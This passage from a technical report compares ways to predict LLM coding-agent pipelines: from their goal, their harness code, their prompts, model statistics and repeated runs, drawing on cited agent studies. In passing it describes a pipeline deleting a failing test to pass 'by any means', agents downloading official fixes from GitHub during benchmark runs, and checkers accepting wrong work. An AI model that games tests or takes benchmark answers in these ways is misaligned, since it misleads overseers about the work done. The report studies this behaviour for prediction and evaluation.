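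Now somebody rearranges the project so that the best action and the usual action differ at every step. The pipeline takes the best action 7 times and the usual one 3 times.

| Forecaster | Ordinary run | Perturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | −10.8 | −13.6 |
| Habit | −10.4 | −28.3 |
| Even guess | −20 | −20 |

The ordinary run favours the habit by odds of only 1.3 to 1, while the perturbed run favours the goal by about 27,000 to 1. When the best action is also the usual one and the pipeline takes it, the habit forecaster gains 0.2 bits on the goal forecaster. When the two actions differ and the pipeline takes the best one, the goal forecaster gains 3.4 bits, as much as the habit forecaster gains in about seventeen ordinary steps. A few runs in which the goal and the habit lead to different actions may therefore be better evidence of a pipeline's goal than a thousand runs on familiar bugs.

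The perturbation could also have produced evidence against the goal. If the pipeline had taken the usual action 7 times and the best one 3 times, the habit would have scored −14.0 and the goal −24.8.

Part of the habit's loss comes from overconfidence. If its forecaster could revise his probabilities after the run and give the usual action 0.3, he would score −19.9, about the same as guessing, so forecasters should commit to their probabilities before the run. The example also assumes that the goal forecaster can tell which action is best. In a real project he often can't, and his mistakes will lower the goal's score even if the goal is right.

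Some perturbations don't distinguish a goal from a habit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, steer through grids drawn in text towards a goal square. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to the model's performance. This is good evidence against a habit such as "go right first", but a habit of moving towards whatever looks like a target would work equally well after all four changes.

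Another of their tests targeted that habit. In some grids the agent had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. They then removed the door but left the now useless key. About 97% of the agent's moves were still optimal for reaching the goal square, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The goal predicts most of this behaviour. A forecaster who also knew about the attraction to keys would predict the mistakes better, since the goal alone doesn't show which mistakes are more likely. GPT-OSS-20B is a small model, and a stronger one might ignore the key.

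### Missing cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score measures an objective property of the system. Most of their objections are variations on the mouse example.

If there is no cheese in the grid, every route is as good as any other, and a mouse that wanders at random behaves just like one that is looking for cheese. Random and perfect behaviour are also the same for a stone that wants cheese, because it can't move. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns, so we can't tell from its path whether it wanted to.

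MEG is 0 in all three cases if we count only whether the system reaches the target. When no action changes the utility, the even guess is the only policy left in step 2, so the score is the even guess minus itself, which is zero. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores zero for any utility it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in a grid without cheese, so every mouse in it is as goal-directed as it could be.

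The reply is correct, and it shows that a zero doesn't mean the mouse doesn't want cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues had said that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness, and MEG gives the right answer as a measure of evidence. A pipeline whose project has no tests will "pass" whatever it does, so we can't tell from its record whether it was trying to pass.

A further difficulty with the black hole is that the score depends on what we choose to record as well as on the mouse. If we record only where the mouse ends up, its choices make no difference. If we also record when it gets there, they do, because a mouse that runs straight at the hole arrives sooner than one that dawdles. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on what we record among the limits of their measure, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to call such a score objective.

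The objection about granularity is more serious. We can add a condition to any goal described by a list of conditions and get a different goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or only claim it for later. Similarly, a pipeline's goal may be to pass a test, to pass it without breaking other tests, or to pass it with a small edit. If all three goals predict the same actions in the runs we have seen, they get the same score.

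This refutes the claim that a high score identifies exactly one goal. We can still compare two stated goals by looking for a case where they imply different actions and scoring them on it. But some finer distinctions will always remain untested, so we shouldn't describe a pipeline's goal more precisely than our perturbations justify.

Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. The mice choose at the same moment, and each can see the other's past choices. If they compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival turn away from the cheese has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' method assumes a single decision-maker in an environment that doesn't reason about it, and the known ways of dropping that assumption become unmanageable as the number of choices grows.

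The objection applies to pipelines in which one model writes and another criticises, if each adapts to the other. It is a problem for this way of deriving predictions from the goal. Log scores still work, because they need only a probability for each action, however the forecaster arrived at it. A forecaster could use a rough estimate of what the critic will accept. If the estimate is poor, the goal's predictions will score badly, and we might wrongly blame the goal.

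Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to a thousand small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, but a classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. They concluded that networks can reach the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognise it. This is weak evidence about language models, since the networks were tiny and the classifier saw only raw weights. Arghal and colleagues decoded the approximate positions of the agent and the goal square from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, but this doesn't show that the model has the goal of reaching that square.

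Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful heuristics in suitable settings if people state the assumptions. For safety, they would rather observe what agents do in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents want. They acknowledge that these simulations may stop being relevant as people find new uses for the agents.

### Many permissible goals

Work on "as-if agency" studies when we can treat a system as if it were an agent, and leaves open whether it really is one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, start with how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. They then imagine an environment that the system might believe it is in, together with a signal for success. They call it "permissible" to credit the system with those beliefs and that goal if no other behaviour would give a better chance of at least one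 success in that environment.

Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. If success never depends on what the system does, as in the grid without cheese, then any behaviour is optimal. For every system that behaves deterministically, there is also an environment in which its behaviour is the *only* optimal one. We can construct it by supposing that the system loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from its actual behaviour.

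They present this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' method. If every deterministic behaviour is the unique best way to pursue some goal, behaviour alone doesn't seem enough to tell agents from devices. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which contains the proofs, questions whether anyone can make that distinction even in principle.

A permissible goal may still be useless for prediction. To predict ten steps with four options each from the goal "do exactly this", we have to write all ten actions into the goal. That takes 20 bits, which is exactly what a perfect forecast saves over an even guess, so we gain nothing, just as we gain nothing by attributing to Dennett's lectern a desire to stay put. "Get the tests to pass" is a few words long and applies to thousands of runs. If we penalize each goal for its length, as Orseau and colleagues did in the general version of their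 method, goals written to fit a single run score poorly. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework cannot rank permissible attributions, and suspect that a way to rank them will come from the limits on what a system can remember and compute.

A length penalty doesn't rule out rival goals that are also short. Suppose a pipeline deletes a failing test. It may want the tests to pass by any means, or it may want correct code and believe that the test is out of date. Each goal, combined with a suitable belief, predicts the deletion. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this problem is harder for language models than for animals. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and work out from its actions what it believes. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. To separate the two explanations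 of the deleted test, we could state in the project's documentation that the test is current and see whether the pipeline still deletes it.

Even complete knowledge of the mechanism may leave several interpretations open. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we know how a machine's internal states change and ask, without comparing forecasts, whether we can read each state as a set of beliefs. The beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires when new input arrives, and the machine must always do what is best according to them. The beliefs need not be true, since a machine can reason consistently about a world that doesn't exist.

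This is a much stricter test than permissibility, but more than one interpretation can pass it. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) found, for beliefs without goals, that a system's dynamics don't determine which interpretation is correct. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) also leaves the choice to the observer. Observers who choose differently can still compare log scores wherever their interpretations give different forecasts. If the forecasts never differ, the choice doesn't affect prediction.

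## What the code, the prompts and past behaviour predict

So far, this report has compared predictions from the goal only with weak baselines, such as treating every outcome as equally likely or relying on a habit learned from past runs. An engineer can also read the control code, read the prompts, look up how the model behaves elsewhere, and run the pipeline a few times. All four methods could be called predicting a pipeline from its design, but they differ greatly in reliability and in which questions they can answer.

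### The control code

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agent harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures. *C* builds the model's input, *U* carries out the action that the model requests and records the result, and *T* decides when to stop. Until *T* ends the run, the harness repeats these steps:

cₜ = *C*(sₜ)
aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)
(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ *U*(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the run at step *t*, including the history, files, plan and remaining budget. The model's input is cₜ, its response is aₜ, and the environment returns oₜ. The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from", and π gives the model's probability for each response.

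Someone who knows the state and has read the code can work out the model's exact input. Once the model has responded, they can also work out what the harness will do with the response. They can't work out the response itself from the code.

In the date-parsing pipeline, the code fixes what each call receives, the order of the steps and the five-attempt limit. If the memory keeps only the last error message, the planning call after the third failure won't contain the error from the first. The permission rules determine whether an edit to the test file would go through. These predictions are almost certain, barring a bug in the harness, a crash or an update. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a finding that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day.

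When the code fixes a step, knowing the goal can't improve on a prediction made from the code. The code also helps a little with steps that the model chooses. For example, if the permission rules block edits during planning, a forecaster who was guessing evenly among four actions can rule one out, which lowers the log loss from 2 bits per step to about 1.6. A forecaster who predicts from the goal can also use these rules.

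The code sets limits but doesn't determine how often runs will reach them. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Goose and OpenHands-SDK stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had a 15-minute time limit but no turn limit. These settings were enough to predict that no OpenCode run would fail by running out of turns, and none of the 100 did. But the 40-turn limit accounted for one Goose failure with Qwen 3.6 Plus and eight with MiniMax M2.5, and nobody could have predicted that difference from the code.

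Reading the code can also correct a prediction made from the goal. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with the relevant truths that its experience has made available, and in a pipeline the code determines what becomes available. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, inspected 237 runs of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a harness called Nanobot. In 38 of them, Nanobot replaced the result of a tool call, before the model received it, with a notice about shortening the history. Someone who saw the model open a file whose contents were replaced this way would wrongly have credited it with knowing them. In one of these runs, the model repeatedly reread small pieces of source code and didn't start writing its repair until its 46th request.

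Code can predict the verdicts of some checkers but not others. If the checker is a test suite, the verdict follows from the tests and the code being repaired. If it is a second call to a model, the code guarantees only that the call takes place. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) studied a checker of this second kind on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. The checker was the same model that had done the work, but it received at most the last eight messages and had no access to the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), so about four in ten of the results it accepted were wrong. We can tell from the design that the checker couldn't turn a wrong result into a right one, because it ran after the work was over, but the rejection rates had to be measured by experiment.

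### Are prompts part of the design?

The system prompt in the running example tells the model to keep its changes small. It is natural to treat this instruction as part of the design, like the limit of five attempts, because developers write both and often store them in the same place.

Once somebody has written "stop after five failures" in a programming language, a computer carries it out by fixed rules, which an engineer could also follow by hand, as Dennett imagined doing for the chess program. No fixed rule leads from the prompt "keep your changes small" to a particular edit. To predict the edit, we have to decide what a sensible reader would count as small when a parser has mixed up day and month, and then assume that the model will try to comply. We are then crediting the model with understanding the sentence and with the goal of following it, so "it will do what the prompt says" is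 a prediction from the intentional stance.

One objection is that the design stance always assumes that parts do their jobs. Following instructions is the model's job because developers trained it to do so, just as ringing at the set time is an alarm clock's job. This explains why we are often right to expect compliance. But we can't tell which action would follow an instruction until we interpret it, which we do by asking what a competent reader would do. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without this step.

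A forecast can also be wrong if it assumes that a model will use only the tools on offer. Goose offers a tool for running shell commands, which can display any text file, and another for reading images. In Yao and colleagues' study, Qwen3.8-27B called tools that didn't exist 69 times across 261 runs in Goose, and 68 of those calls were for "read" or "read_file". The same model made no such calls in OpenCode, which does have a reading tool. Other models in Goose used the shell to read text files.

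Different models behave differently even with the same code and instructions, so these don't settle what a pipeline does. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models from eight families six small programming tasks in each of three harnesses. They then used a statistical classifier to identify each model from the record of what it did, including which files it inspected, whether it tested after its last edit and how it reported its work. The classifier was right 91% of the time in OpenCode, 96% in mini-swe-agent and 99% in OpenHands, compared with about 4% for random guessing.

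Some of the differences appear where the instructions leave a choice. One task was to fix a function that mishandled blank text, and in the basic version the agent could choose whether to test the repair. In three example runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file first, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. In another pair of tasks, the agent was instructed to convert usernames to lower case, not to modify the tests, and to follow the specification if a test conflicted with it. In one version, an outdated test required the original capitals. Leaving this pair out lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, more than leaving out either of the other pairs. The drop doesn't show that some models disobeyed, because the classifier also used the order of their actions and the way they described them.

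There is a good case for treating prompts as design after all, because an engineer can use a prompt for prediction without reading it. He can run the pipeline with and without the sentence about small changes, record how often each action occurs, and treat the sentence as a switch with a measured effect. If he also measures a second sentence, he may be able to estimate what both will do together. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the effects of prompt changes on a model's probabilities roughly added up.

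This is a legitimate design-side method, and it doesn't assume that the model understands anything. Its weakness is that a developer who replaces "keep your changes small" with "touch only the parser" has no measurements for the new wording. He can reason from sentences with similar meanings, but to judge that similarity he again has to ask how a reader would understand them.

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on both views. They gave the model either a written plan for a customer-service task or shuffled words from the shop's policy, with the same word count and packaging, on the same kind of task. Across 265 matched comparisons, the plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points over the shuffled text, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The shuffled text did about as well as no added text. So the gain depended on what the text said, as we'd expect if the model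 uses the plan as a reader would. The comparison can't separate word order from word choice, though, because the shuffled words came from the policy, not the plan.

The gain from the plan also differed between models. It was largest for DeepSeek Flash and Qwen and close to zero for Kimi. A prompt's effect on one model may therefore not hold for another.

### What a model's probabilities show

A third method uses what is already known about the model. The simplest version is to look up its score on a benchmark, or to assume that larger models do better. Fujikawa and colleagues found a more informative version that doesn't require running the model as an agent at all:

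1. Two models attempted 250 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent controls through text. This produced 500 recorded runs with 10,388 steps in total.
2. Each of 100 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) received the history up to each of these steps. The researchers computed the probability that it gave to the action in the recording.
3. They took the logarithm of each probability and subtracted the model's own average. The remaining 10,388 numbers show which actions the model finds more natural in which situations, whatever its general level of confidence.
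4. To predict the success rate of one model, they used the known success rates of the other 99, giving the most weight to models with similar numbers.

The distance between two models *i* and *j* is

*D*ᵢⱼ = √( (1/*M*) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)² )

where the sum runs over all *M* = 10,388 steps and z is the model's adjusted log probability at a step. Two models are close if they find the same actions likely in the same places.

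The researchers ran all 100 models in the same simple harness, which showed the last four steps and asked directly for the next action. They compared the predicted and actual success rates on 50 tasks in each of four environments. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means there is none.

| Environment | Model size alone | Nearest models | Linear fit to the numbers | Linear fit plus size |
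|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web pages) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

In ALFWorld, where the recordings came from, the nearest-models method had a typical error of 9 percentage points. It transferred fairly well to TextWorld and BFCL but badly to MiniWoB++, where predicting from model size would have been more accurate. The method doesn't require running the model being predicted, but it does require running the other 99 models in the same environment.

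Close models also behaved alike, which matters more for predicting a pipeline than its success rate does. Fujikawa and colleagues counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one model's sequence of actions into another's. In ALFWorld, a model's five nearest neighbours were 0.88 standard deviations more similar to it than the remaining models. The figure was 0.40 for the five models closest in size and 0.65 for the five closest in success rate. Part of the 0.88 comes from models of the same family resembling each other, but the figure was still 0.60 with only neighbours from other families. In the other three environments, the nearest models were only about as similar as models with the same success rate.

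We can use these distances to estimate how much log score we lose, on average, when we forecast one agent's run using another agent's probabilities instead of its own. This average loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fujikawa and colleagues measured it directly for the 28 pairs among eight models. The ranking of pairs by divergence agreed closely with the ranking by distance (a rank correlation of 0.95), but the estimates based on distance were too high by a median factor of 7.5. An engineer could therefore use the distances to choose the best stand-in for a model, but not to work out how many bits of log score the substitution would lose.

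They applied the same method to harnesses. Using 12 models and recordings of customer-service tasks, they started from the simple harness and added one component at a time: retrieving old steps, summarising the history, rewriting a plan before each action, or reasoning before each action. They measured how each component changed a model's numbers, added these changes together to predict the effect of combining components, and compared the prediction with the measured effect.

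For pairs of components, the predicted and measured movements had a median cosine of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction, and their lengths were almost the same. The prediction was most accurate for retrieval combined with planning (0.97) and least accurate for planning combined with reasoning (0.81), which moved the model less far than the sum predicted. With three components the cosine was 0.82. For pairs in tests with only six models, it was 0.63 in ALFWorld and 0.81 on bug-repair tasks. The effects of harness changes are therefore roughly additive for a given model, and an engineer who has measured each component's effect can make a fair estimate of their combined effect. Nobody has shown this for harnesses with differently designed components.

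The method requires the probability that a model gives to an action chosen by somebody else, and many commercial services don't provide it. For the date-parsing pipeline, we could use an open-weight model's position among the others to estimate roughly how likely it is to succeed and which models would approach the work similarly, but even then we couldn't predict which line of the parser it will change.

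### Running the pipeline

The most direct method is to copy the project, run the pipeline on it many times and count what happens. If it opens the parser first in 18 of 20 runs, we can expect it to do so about 90% of the time. With more runs in the same situation, the observed frequencies approach the true ones, and no forecaster with the same information can do better on average than one who knows the true frequencies. Predicting from the pipeline's goal therefore can't beat this method when enough runs are available.

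Runs vary even when nothing has changed. Liu and Han reran the same model in the same harness on 45 difficult bug-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The median rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, or about six out of 45. They also cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged pipeline gave overall scores up to 6 points apart. Some of this variation remained at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most likely next word.

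Sampling is much less informative about rare actions. If the pipeline never edits the test in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 runs without an edit, it could still be as high as 3%. The average API cost in Yao and colleagues' study was about 25 cents per task, so 100 runs would cost roughly $25, which is affordable for one bug but not for every bug the pipeline might be given.

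The results also apply only to the situation that we copied. In their early runs, Liu and Han gave the pipelines access to the web, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the pipelines downloaded the official repair from GitHub. The researchers discarded these runs and blocked the network. Somebody who sampled only the offline runs would have learned a lot about how the pipelines repair code, but nothing about what they do when they can download the answer. The pipeline's goal may be more helpful in such a case.

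### How much the harness matters

What an engineer learns about a model in one harness may not all hold in another. To find out how much does, researchers keep the model fixed and change the harness, or keep the harness fixed and change the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, points out that if two agents differ in both, researchers can't tell from their records whether the model or the harness caused a difference in behaviour.

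In Vats and Golev's experiment, switching the harness changed the share of tasks solved by at most 8 percentage points for either model, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance with 50 tasks. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) used per solved task seemed to differ far more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many as Goose, though I suspect much of this gap comes from how the tokens were counted.

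The figures for Goose work out to roughly 700 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low if every turn sends the growing conversation back to the model. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes. In Yao and colleagues' study, with different models and tasks, Goose used about 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode about 331,000.

The harness also affected how runs failed. With both models, OpenHands-SDK often accepted plausible but wrong solutions or ran out of turns, while OpenCode and Goose never accepted such solutions. Vats and Golev describe a distinct pattern of failure for each harness, but their counts separate OpenHands-SDK from the other two more clearly than they separate Goose from OpenCode, which had the same most common failure.

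Yao and colleagues compared seven harnesses with ten models on 274 office and programming tasks, scoring each from 0 to 100 with partial credit. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points. It scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, where it kept calling reading tools that were missing. No harness was best for every model.

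To see whether a model and a harness suit each other, they compared each score with the one we'd expect from the model's average and the harness's average:

expected score = model's average + harness's average − overall average

Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8 across the harnesses, Goose averaged 62.5 across the models, and the overall average was 65.0. An engineer who knew only these averages would have expected the pair to score about 50, which is 24 points more than it did. This doesn't contradict Fujikawa and colleagues' finding that the effects of harness changes roughly add up, because they measured each component's effect separately for every model.

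Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Even seven equally good harnesses would get different scores from single runs. But chance is unlikely to explain all the gaps, since Nanobot scored lowest with six of the ten models.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated runs in the same harness. On the 45 difficult tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. A model's result on a task in another harness therefore predicts whether it will solve that task about as well as its previous result in the same harness does. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points.

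One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. Many of its responses hit the output length limit, and OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue a response that has been cut off. Another was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the difficult tasks. Such effects are hard to find in a small sample, because a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of about a dozen points only half the time.

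Two other comparisons found larger gaps between harnesses. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks in several languages, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92% of tasks in Claude Code and 70% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's results in four harnesses differed by at most 1 point. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5's scores on a public leaderboard of command-line tasks ranged from 34% in Mini-SWE-Agent to 50% in Codex CLI. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 each did best in a harness from their own developer, which may be because the developer trained the model with that harness. The leaderboard is weaker evidence, because different teams submitted the results under uncontrolled conditions.

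Changing the model usually affects success more than changing the harness. In Claude Code, the weakest model Liu and Han tested solved 10 or 11 of the 45 difficult tasks, and the strongest solved 36 or 37. They also cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, on which scores differed by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness and by up to 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model. Vats and Golev found that changing the model and changing the harness made differences of similar size, but they compared only two models, which were similar in strength.

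An engineer who wants to know whether the date parser will get fixed therefore needs to know the model first. The harness matters more if he wants to know what the run will cost, how it will end if it fails, or whether the model will struggle with the tools. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier separately for each harness, so their results don't show that a model keeps its working habits in a new harness.

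For the date-parsing pipeline, the methods divide up the questions like this:

| Question | Best method | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a sixth attempt? | Control code | No, unless the harness has a bug |
| Which error message will the next planning call receive? | Control code | The one that the memory keeps |
| Could the pipeline change the test file? | Control code | Yes, if the permission rules allow it |
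| Will the edits be small? | Prompt, then past runs with the same prompt and model | Probably, if the model follows the instruction |
| Will the model run the tests itself before it reports that it has finished? | Past runs of the same model in the same harness | Depends on the model if the prompt doesn't ask for it |
| Would another open-weight model do about as well? | Statistics of the model | A rough estimate, better on familiar kinds of task |
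| How often will the parser be fixed within five attempts? | Repeated runs on a copy of the project | A frequency, with a margin that shrinks as runs accumulate |
| What will the run cost? | Repeated runs of the same model and harness | Can differ several times over between harnesses |
| What will the pipeline do in a project unlike any that it has run on? | None of the four is reliable beyond the limits set in code | The goal may predict better |

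## Conditions under which the goal predicts better

An engineer who has the control code and a record of past runs can answer many questions about a pipeline without mentioning its goal. The goal is most likely to improve on his answers when:

1. many sequences of steps lead to the same result
2. the pipeline is able to do the task
3. the loop corrects disturbances
4. the checker measures what the user asked for
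5. the question is about the outcome of the run, not the next step
6. running the pipeline first would be expensive or dangerous

A forecast from the goal may be right but unnecessary if only one sequence of steps would work, or if the engineer can easily run the pipeline on a copy of the project. The forecast is likely to be wrong if the pipeline can't do the task or the checker accepts bad work.

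### Many routes to one result

Suppose somebody moves the date parser to another folder just before a run. In twenty earlier runs, the model began by opening the file at its old path. A forecaster who relies on those runs would expect it to do so again and may be right, but the runs don't show what the model does when the file is missing. The control code is enough to predict that the model will plan, edit and test, in that order, but not where it will look. Someone who knows the goal can predict that the model will find the function, either by searching for its name or by following the reference in the test file, and repair it in its new folder.

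Some habits would still work after the function is moved to a new folder. If the model always starts by searching the project for the function's name, the search will lead to the new folder, and the habit will predict the model's behavior as well as the goal does. We therefore have to know the habit before we can choose a change that breaks it.

The number of routes matters because a forecaster has to divide probability among them. If thirty routes are equally likely, the best forecast gives each a probability of 1/30, for a log loss of 4.9 bits per run. If all thirty end with a repaired parser, a forecast that gives that result a probability of 1 has zero loss. When there is only one sensible route, such as adding a missing comma, the goal has no such advantage because that edit is also the usual one.

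A fixed workflow is the extreme case because the code sets the order of the steps, so the goal can only help predict what the model writes in each one. The outer loop of the date-parsing pipeline is fixed in this way, so the goal mainly helps predict the editing step.

### Ability and the attempt limit

Suppose the fault is in a compiled library that the pipeline can't change. Someone who predicts from the goal alone will wrongly expect the test to pass. Someone who has read the control code will expect at most five attempts, and someone with a record of similar faults will expect failure. The goal may still help predict what the attempts will look like, since the model will probably try to work around the library.

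How much the attempt limit matters depends on the chance *p* that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance of success within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | Within five attempts | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% |

In the top row, "the test will pass" is a good forecast and the limit hardly matters. In the middle row, the forecaster needs to know the limit, which is in the code. In the bottom row, the best forecast is that the run will use up its attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because an error message can improve the next attempt. But the pipeline's memory keeps only the last message, so the third attempt may repeat the mistake of the first.

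The goal also predicts single steps less well when the task is harder. Arghal and colleagues found no significant change in GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour when they reflected or rotated its grids, but they did find a significant change when they made the grids harder. All of its moves were optimal for reaching the goal square in grids without inner walls, compared with 67% in the most maze-like grids. The share of optimal moves was 97% in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest.

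Some of these mistakes may come from false beliefs about the grid. The researchers decoded a rough map from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Part of this is chance, because any map makes at least one of the four moves right. Over all moves, the decoded map predicted slightly less accurately than the real grid (82.5% against about 87%), so a forecaster without access to the activations wouldn't have lost much.

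An agent may also have an ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model applies to the goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if the result was poor, and a score of 0 means it did no better than choosing at random.

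In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of three to five blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. To find the result with full use of ability, the researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of one block when that was its only task. They then simulated which blocks it would choose with errors of that size. A random pair of blocks averages 15 cm. If the simulation gives 18 cm and the model's actual towers average 17 cm, its score is 2/3. (The 17 and 18 are invented.)

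Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, meaning that they did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in the system prompt improved its towers, but not to the level that its abilities allowed. Someone predicting from the goal and a model's measured abilities would therefore expect better towers than most of these models built.

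Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, which may use more of their ability. The researchers also tested the models without a harness, and noted that training models to give short answers may make them measure less carefully. A developer could close some of the gap by writing a harness that requires five measurements per block. One could then predict the number of measurements from the code, and would need the goal only to predict the choice of blocks.

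The harness also affects what a model can do. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 25 psychological tasks with five memory designs. In the N-back task, the player sees a series of items and says whether each one matches the item a fixed number of places earlier. Without any memory of earlier rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered "no match" on 96% of trials and scored 49.7%, where 50% is chance. With the full history, the same model with the same instructions scored 77.5%. An engineer could have predicted the failure from the code that builds the model's input, because it left out the earlier items.

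### Disturbances

Suppose the project's search tool returns an error the first time the model uses it. If the control code automatically retries failed calls, the error may never reach the model, and the code is enough to predict what happens. If the code only copies the error into the model's next input, the goal predicts that the model will try something else, such as listing the files in each folder. Records of runs in which the tool always worked don't show how the model responds to an error.

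Everitt and colleagues tested disturbances of this kind. The model had to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. At each step there was a 20% chance that a random action would replace the one it had chosen, and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear with the report on the towers. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to what their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o fell further short of what theirs allowed. They were almost perfect at building towers to a given plan when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models on the full task.

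In another test, the tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models that were more likely to rebuild also had higher goal-directedness scores. Persistence therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, at least in these block-building tests. A forecaster can measure it once and use it to predict how a pipeline will respond to disturbances he hasn't seen.

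Even with feedback, a pipeline may not follow its goal when the goal changes. In one game in Cao and colleagues' study, the player chooses a door and then makes a second choice that may lead to a reward. After a rewarded round, people repeated their first choice only 25% of the time if the goal had been reversed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated it 81% to 99% of the time with all four designs that gave it a memory, and so did GPT-5.6 Luna with three of them. In this game, predicting that the agent would repeat its first choice would have been much more accurate than predicting from the new goal.

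The memory seems to increase repetition. Over the whole game, the three models repeated their first choice 36% to 48% of the time without a memory and 67% to 96% of the time with the full history. The memory that raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score on the N-back task therefore also made its choices in this game more habitual. The models had to answer with a single number without reasoning first, and a model that can reason before it acts may notice the new goal more often. But if a harness keeps a long record of a model's earlier choices in the model's input, we should test for habits before we rely on the goal to predict its behavior.

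### What the checker measures

Suppose the checker runs the test by name, and somebody has renamed the test. If the code counts a missing test as a failure, the pipeline may go through all five attempts even though the first one repaired the parser. If it counts a missing test as no failures, the run will end after one round, whatever the model has changed. An engineer can tell which will happen by reading the code. Someone who predicts from the goal or from habit would expect the pipeline to repair the parser quickly and stop.

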